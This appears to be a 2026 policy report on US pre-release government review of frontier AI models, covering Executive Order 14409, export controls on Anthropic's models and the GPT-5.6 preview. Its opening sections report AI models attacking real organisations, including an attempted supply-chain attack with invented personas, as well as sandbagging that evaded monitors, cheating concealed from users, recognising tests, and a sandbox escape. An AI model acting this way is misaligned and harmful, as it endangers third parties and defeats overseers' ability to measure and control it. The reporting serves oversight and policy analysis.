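Testing a model with its filters off is risky. In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

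In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI was not monitoring the test itself in real time. Some of the task prompts were also faulty and led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the models could attack but did not explain what internet use was allowed.

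AISI has since started building live monitoring and finer network controls, and now requires a reason for connecting a test to the internet. These precautions make tests more work to prepare and may make them less realistic, since a model confined to approved sites cannot do everything a human attacker could.

### What a short test can miss

Success on a well-designed task is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A model that completes an attack in one of every ten attempts, on average, will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Testers who stop there will record a score of zero, even though an attacker could try a hundred times.

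Testers can also stop each attempt too early. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes both a model's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. In OpenAI's expert-led browser test, Astra worked without human guidance and first succeeded after 29 hours, so it would have failed a test with a one-day limit. The version of the browser it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

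The model may change after the testers finish. A month after the Mythos Preview launch, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower, a range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The April result was accurate for the version AISI had tested, but anyone who relied on it in May would have underestimated the model.

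General estimates also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave better. In AISI's sabotage tests, Sol showed signs of recognising a test in 3.2% of ordinary runs and 9% of runs where sabotage had already begun. AISI treats the low sabotage figures with caution because of these rates. The true rates could be higher, because testers can only count cases where a model reveals its suspicion. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared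 with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo said the lower rate could mean either that Sol was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was harder to see.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. AISI ran an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and took steps to conceal from it where it was. The agent still identified AISI and one of the agent's operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some interim versions of Astra learned from a label left in the test software how many correct answers to expect.

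A model that recognises a capability test could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it. The findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can hide an ability, but not that it would do so without instructions. That is still a problem for a government that relies on a low score.

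Cheating distorts scores in the other direction. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and Sol attempted it in 12% of samples. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, detected so much cheating by Sol that it did not consider its usual measurement reliable. It instead used other test results and incident reports from OpenAI to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

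### What longer or deeper access adds

Testers benefit most clearly from seeing a model's reasoning. AISI tested automated monitors that try to catch a model doing something harmful during an otherwise legitimate task. Monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than those that could read its reasoning. In another test, AISI asked Sol for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks. Sol often described its own strategy as cheating in its reasoning, while playing this down or omitting it in its message to the user. Without the reasoning, testers would have had to discover the cheating from the work. AISI had Sol's full reasoning but not that of the older models, so it advised caution in comparing them.

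The evidence on extra time is less direct. The longer Astra run and the repeated rounds of testing on Sol's safeguards both produced findings that a single quick test would have missed, but neither compared two teams given the same model for different periods. More time doesn't guarantee more findings. Four private companies tested Astra's safeguards with feedback from inside the system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

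With more time, testers can develop new tests. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it reported that the model had received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a new AISI evaluation, published on 28 September, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had discovered Mythos 5's real attempt at such an attack only on 28 July, about five weeks before Astra's release.

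## What does the US executive order of June 2026 ask of developers?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which AI developers can show the government a powerful model before other organisations get it. The order places no duty on developers. Section 3 briefly outlines the framework and gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details. A White House official said the agencies met the deadline, but the administration has kept the result private.

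### Section 3, clause by clause

The Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They need only consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The definition considers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

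Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't work out on its own whether its model qualifies. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) contrasts the secret threshold with the previous federal threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, which a developer could calculate before training began. De Mooy accepts that computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a little further training can change what a model can do. One advantage of a secret test is that a model is less likely to have memorised the answers.

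Clause (b) lists three things that developers "would be able to" do under the framework:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The framework has to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
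3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners, organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for disagreements between the developer and the government. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by July the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Section 2 directs CISA to help provide covered models, where appropriate, to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The companies' own programmes rarely reach these operators directly.

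Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement by this order without a statute to back it.

The clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after the signing. Section 5 also rules out enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under the order to hold the government to 30 days.

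### When the 30 days end

Many summaries say the order gives the government a model 30 days before the public gets it. Breaking Defense (2026), for example, described early access "for 30 days prior to publication". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, kept the order's words "up to" but also treated the period as ending at the public release.

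The text in the Federal Register sets a maximum of 30 days, and the period ends when other trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, states this end point correctly.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 November. The table shows when the government would get the model under the order's wording and under the common misreading.

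| Reading | Government gets the model | Head start over partners | Head start over the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order's wording, with the full 30 days | 1 September | 30 days | 75 days |
| The order's wording, with a short period | 28 September | 3 days | 48 days |
| "30 days before public release" | 16 October | None: partners have had it for 15 days | 30 days |

The order's wording gives the government access to the model before other companies get it, though possibly by only a few days. Under the misreading, dozens of companies could be using the model before a government tester had seen it.

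The order also sets no minimum time between release to partners and release to the public. If a developer released the model to the public the day after giving it to partners, the two readings would differ by one day. If the developer has no partner stage, the 30 days have no stated end point. Because the count runs back from a date the developer "plans", someone also has to decide what happens when the plan changes.

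### How 90 days became 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony roughly three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Its section 3 is almost the same as the signed order's, except that the ceiling is 90 days. It includes the clause against licensing, and its 90 days also end at release to other trusted partners.

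The first news of the draft described different terms. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* reported that developers would share models "at least 90 days before public release", which is a minimum rather than a maximum and has a different end point. Either Axios received an imprecise summary, or officials changed the text in the following days.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the US lead over China. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the president, had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before, according to Politico reporting cited by Gizmodo. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that a federal review could slow them down, and he feared that a voluntary process would one day become mandatory. A source quoted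 in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave the simpler explanation that Trump "just hates regulation".

Accounts conflict over who else intervened. The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had persuaded Trump not to sign. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* reports that Musk said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg.

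The Standard also cites reports that technology companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Trump signed the 30-day version 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites one source who credited Sacks with securing the shorter period and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. A commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* instead considered the signing a significant loss for Sacks, because almost everything else in the rejected draft survived.

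Thirty days looks like a compromise between 90 and 14. None of these accounts explains why the negotiators settled on that number or mentions how long the tests would take.

### What is known of the August framework

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*.

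Everything reported about the framework's specific rules comes from unnamed sources. The official who confirmed that the framework was finished also spoke anonymously. That official suggested in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* that the framework was unclassified, unlike the benchmark and the threshold, but that this was no reason to "broadcast" it.

The exclusion of open-weight models is the most widely reported detail. It appears in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which attributes it to three people, and in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Some of these reporters may have spoken to the same people, but nobody has contradicted them, and officials later discussed ending the exemption.

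Reports differ slightly on how the models are defined. Ramkumar describes them as closed US models whose hacking abilities are state-of-the-art on performance benchmarks. Axios' sources described them as closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said the framework did not clearly define either term, and one summed up the government's message to companies as "you know what I mean".

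A phrase like "state of the art" makes the threshold depend on how a model compares with its competitors. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX. Yet a model that is a year behind the leaders can do as much damage as the leaders' models could a year earlier. A fixed threshold for hacking ability, which clause (a) of the order seems to set, would cover such a model however far ahead its competitors were.

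Only Axios' unnamed sources have described the practical rules. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that attackers could target sensitive model details in federal systems, a risk that storage rules and logs would reduce.

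The framework would also limit employees' access to the model, but Axios does not specify whether these are the government's or the developer's. Limiting government employees' access would protect the company's property, while limiting the developer's own employees would restrict internal use before release.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, instead of early versions. Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more accurate, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find. It also shortens the period between the government's review and the public release, when trusted partners are supposed to have the model under the order.

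### What has changed since August

The administration has not announced any change to the framework or published its text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that there were no plans to publish the text, and the order doesn't require it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for a copy. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News, or on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

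Officials began to reconsider the exemption for open-weight models almost at once. At the 4 August meeting, they told companies that they might extend the framework to such models, according to two unnamed people cited in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). A week later, a White House official told WIRED that this would probably happen in the coming months. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of the WIRED report, open models would come under the framework once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. That standard would be fixed, unlike "state of the art", which shifts as models improve.

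The officials had commercial as well as security reasons. If only closed models could get the government's approval, customers might avoid open models even when they were cheaper. But some officials worried that a test of up to 30 days would itself hold back developers of open models. In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question, so if officials have made the extension, they have not announced it.

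### The order and the six parts of a notice period

The order settles some details of a notice period but leaves important gaps in all six of its parts. The unpublished framework may fill some of these gaps, but sources told Axios in September that companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models were covered.

| Part | What the order settles | What it leaves open |
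|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The NSA director's designation, based on a classified cyber benchmark | The threshold, and any danger other than hacking |
| Start of the clock | The period comes before the planned release to trusted partners | Whether it starts with a notice or with working access, and whether a changed model restarts it |
| Length | At most 30 days | Any minimum, and any grounds for an extension |
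| Who is told | The federal government, then trusted partners | Which officials, which partners, and whether foreign governments can be partners |
| What they may do | Use the model, within rules that the framework sets | Whether agencies may use it for their own operations, and what they may tell partners |
| What happens at the end | Section 3 creates no licence | What follows if testers find a serious danger or haven't finished |

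Government use matters because the NSA has an interest in finding software flaws as well as repairing them. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum on AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum tells agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The order does not settle whether an access window may also serve that purpose.

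De Mooy argues that when the review period ends, the developer should be allowed by default to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Officials would then have to finish the review on time or justify the delay. The order has no such rule because it never requires the developer to wait. A company could release a covered model on the first day of the review, and the government would have to use some other law to stop it.

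## What happened when the US government held back models in 2026?

The US government held back new models from two developers in June 2026, before it had finished the framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release. Both restrictions had ended by 9 July. In September, OpenAI's chief executive confirmed that the administration had also reviewed GPT-6 Astra. Much less is known about the other major releases since August.

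### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, AISI, private testing firms and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

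Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

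The directive barred only foreign users from the two models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including American companies and the American security teams in Project Glasswing. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said that day that it had received only verbal evidence, about a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It later identified the source as the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that this standard would prevent every leading developer from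 releasing new models, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness of this sort.

This account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in getting its models back. The company did have outside support from Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company. After reviewing an analysis of the Amazon research, he told reporters that he found no risk in it that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press). In Anthropic's own tests, other models also found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners could still get the capabilities shown in the Amazon demonstration elsewhere, despite the directive. The comparison doesn't show how much further a skilled attacker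 could have taken the same technique, which is presumably what worried officials.

### How the two models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, while Fable 5 remained offline. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Anthropic described as "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress".

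Mythos 5 returned first even though it is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, possibly because officials were considering who would use each model. A short list of American organisations is easy to check, and Mythos 5 never depended on the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had got past. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended heavily on those safeguards. The quoted part of Lutnick's letter doesn't confirm this explanation.

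The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The public had used it for three days before losing access for 19. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, including those abroad, so some partners waited longer than two weeks.

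The only technical change Anthropic made to Fable 5 was the new classifier against the Amazon technique, which it trained in close cooperation with the government. If CAISI thought as highly of the original safeguards as Anthropic reported, it is unclear what the 19 days achieved beyond a fix for one technique.

The company also made several promises about future models:

- It will give government partners expanded early access to any model that "materially" advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
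- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and notify officials. It will also share the new safeguards it builds in response and let officials see its threat reports before publication.
- It will take part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order set up.
- It will create teams to work on research priorities it shares with the government.

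Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing practice and new proposals, and didn't say which of them, if any, the government had required. The promise of early access is broader than the June order because it covers national security in general, not only hacking. But unlike the order, it gives no number of days, and Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier enough for the promise to apply.

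The company also set up its own public programme for reporting possible jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site where researchers report security flaws, and its own team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. If these had existed on 9 June, the Amazon finding might have reached Anthropic through a routine channel, but officials could still have acted on it.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

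OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give the model to a small set of approved partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, which relied on an unnamed source, called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

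The request was less sudden than the directive to Anthropic. According to the same source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and officials had already previewed what GPT-5.6 could do. The source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and that the administration was not becoming stricter in general. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

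OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking ability "High", one level below "Critical", its most dangerous class. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported for Fortune that Sol found the beginnings of an exploit in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. The government therefore acted on a model that OpenAI's rules would have allowed the company to release under its existing safeguard plan.

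The preview began on Friday 26 June with about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list. Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company told Fortune that it sent names and officials gave feedback, and that it expected to add more customers the following week. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI treated negative feedback as a refusal. None of them mentions a formal procedure or a way for a rejected customer to appeal.

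OpenAI disliked the arrangement. It said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process "keeps the best tools" from the people and businesses that need them (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). OpenAI said it had accepted the limits as the surest way to a wide release within weeks, and that it was helping the administration design a repeatable process for later models.

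### How the preview ended

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". Late that night OpenAI announced that it would launch GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and other outlets reported on 8 July that the restrictions had ended. The model became generally available on 9 July in three versions. Sol was the strongest, and Terra and Luna were cheaper alternatives.

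A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement to Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The statement accurately describes the June order, which creates no licence, but it fits poorly with Altman's memo. Some critics were already calling the practice an improvised form of licensing.

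The preview lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" that Altman had predicted. The government's request may have delayed the full release by less than that. When the preview began, OpenAI still had two weeks of testing to do in which people would try to break the safeguards, so it might not have opened the model to everyone on 26 June even without the request. The launch date it would otherwise have chosen isn't known.

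The sequence also differed from the one in the June order, which gives the government access to a model before other trusted partners get it. Officials had seen GPT-5.6 beforehand, but CAISI's additional testing appears to have continued while the first 20 customers were already using it. This let those customers start defensive work early, but with a model the government had not finished testing.

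### Why the two companies fared differently

Anthropic received a legal order about Fable 5, which was already on the market, while OpenAI received a request about GPT-5.6, which was not. OpenAI stressed this difference and described its own case as voluntary. The request harmed customers much less because nobody had built anything on GPT-5.6 yet. Anthropic's customers had had three days to start relying on Fable 5 before they lost access on a Friday evening.

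The timing explains part of this, because limiting a model to 20 customers after its public release would mean taking it away from everyone else. But officials had also worked with Anthropic before the model's launch and could have brought up limits then. Either they didn't consider limits necessary until they learned of the Amazon report, or the offices that tested the safeguards weren't the ones that later decided to act.

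Politics may have played a part too. Anthropic was already suing the government after the Pentagon designated it a national security risk and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. O'Brien reported that some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the new scrutiny. David Sacks, for example, complained that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". OpenAI had easier relations with the administration. It is unclear how much this mattered, because there were only two cases and there was a strong technical reason to look closely at both models.

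### The government's review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI itself decided to delay GPT-6 Astra. On 6 August the company concluded from its own tests that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. The next day it announced tighter security, paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and said it would work with government agencies to test the model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

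In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it secured the equipment. It also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. In its 1 September account, OpenAI attributed all these delays to its own safety rules and mentioned no government request.

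The government did review Astra, as Altman confirmed in an interview published on the day of the release, in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He had been less positive about GPT-5.6 in June, when he told staff that the preview was not OpenAI's preferred model for the long term.

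In his published remarks, Altman didn't say how long the review lasted, but the dates allow a rough limit. On 7 August, OpenAI described government testing as something it had yet to do. It gave Astra to the first Daybreak organisations on 3 September. If officials got the model only after the August announcement, they had it for at most 27 days before those organisations did, just under the order's 30-day limit. They could have had it for far less time, or have seen an earlier version before August.

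It is also unclear whether officials asked for changes. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards in those weeks, for instance by adding a system that can stop a task when the model seems to be acting without permission. OpenAI said its own framework required this work for a Critical model, but government findings could have influenced it without anyone saying so.

OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6, yet there were no reports of the government approving Astra's customers one by one. OpenAI's staged rollout may have made this unnecessary, since it already limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The White House had also finished its framework about a month earlier, so officials had less need to improvise.

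### Other releases since August

OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It rated both "High" for hacking, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave them the safeguards it had built for the GPT-5.6 generation. Knowing whether the government reviewed them would help show which models the framework covers. If it covers every model above a fixed level of ability near that of GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol should qualify. If it covers only the state of the art, as reporters' sources have suggested, neither model would qualify, because Astra was already more capable. It is not established whether the government reviewed these two models or the later GPT-6.2 models.

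Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September and reserved Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, as the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) noted. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's June promise of early access should have applied to at least some of these models, given how much Mythos 5.2 improved on its predecessor in a test of hacking ability. However, the promise doesn't show whether a review took place in November, how long officials had the model, or what they said about it.

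Google released Gemini 4 in stages that resemble the order's plan. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It announced another model in the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*) and released it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). By then Google had a testing agreement with CAISI and had commented on the draft framework, so it had a ready way to give the government access. But the stages alone don't show that officials saw either model beforehand, because a company can put security partners first for its own reasons, as Anthropic did in April before there was an order.

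A review of Meta's Muse Wonder, which came out in October, is less likely but still possible. Meta attended the White House's August briefing on the framework, although people familiar with the plan had doubted that it would apply to Meta's models.

This record has gaps, so it is risky to conclude that the government stopped intervening after July. The June cases became public because customers lost a model or couldn't get one. A review that fits into a developer's own schedule doesn't disrupt customers in this way, and under an unpublished voluntary framework neither side has to announce it. Outsiders therefore might not be able to tell whether the government had tested a model for a month or not at all.

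The table sets out the cases. "Not established" means that there is no firm basis for saying whether a review took place.

| Model | What the government did | Who had access meanwhile | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals through export controls on 12 June, after release | Nobody, because Anthropic switched it off for all users | 19 days offline | The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a classifier; access resumed on 1 July |
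| Anthropic Mythos 5 | Applied the same directive | Nobody until 26 June, then selected US organisations | 14 days for the first organisations, longer for some others | Partial approval on 26 June, then the end of the controls on 30 June |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview before general release | About 20 customers at first | 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July | Further CAISI tests and meetings with officials |
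| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed it before release; the delay was OpenAI's own decision | OpenAI and its testers | Length of review unclear; at most 27 days if it began after 7 August | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began the release on 3 September |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
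| Google Gemini 4 | Not established | Cybersecurity partners had Argon from 30 September | 13 days from Carbon's announcement to its general release | Google made Carbon generally available on 10 November |
| Meta Muse Wonder | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

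## Who decides on access, and what limits the government's power?

White House offices, the NSA and the developers jointly decide on access, under rules that aren't public. The June order gives officials no power to block a release. The government has used export controls for that, but lawyers doubt that these cover people who only use a model over the internet.

### Is the arrangement voluntary?

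Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing. No single step created a licensing system, in Conner's view, but together the steps let the administration set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. Conner regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview at the government's request. Altman wrote at the time that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on".

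Critics on the right reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary licensing regime and says that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's policy. The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, had warned in May that any regulatory choke point would become a political tool. It preferred that developers agree to share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The June order, as written, is close to that proposal, so these critics object mainly to how officials have behaved.

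When the GPT-5.6 preview ended, the White House said that companies need no permission. Its later policy also relies on promises. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the companies and the chairs of the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of the commitment's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding and says the companies have until the end of the month to hire outside auditors.

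Whether the arrangement is voluntary depends on what happens to a company that refuses. The only public example involves Anthropic's Fable 5. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak in the model or withdraw it, and used export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. The dispute was about a model already on the market, so it doesn't show that the government would punish a company for skipping the review. But a company that skipped it couldn't be confident that officials wouldn't interfere with its release.

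Companies also have reasons besides fear to cooperate. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading developers gain from the arrangement because government approval lends them legitimacy and they help write rules that newcomers will have to follow. A large company's participation is therefore weak evidence of whether it was coerced or felt free to refuse.

### What export-control law allows

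The order can't serve as the legal basis for a ban, because it invokes no statute and section 3 disclaims any licensing requirement. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that Congress would have to pass a law before an agency could require approval for AI models. It relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Export-control law has an advantage over a new approval law because it is already in force.

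The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the export rules. It can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic in June.

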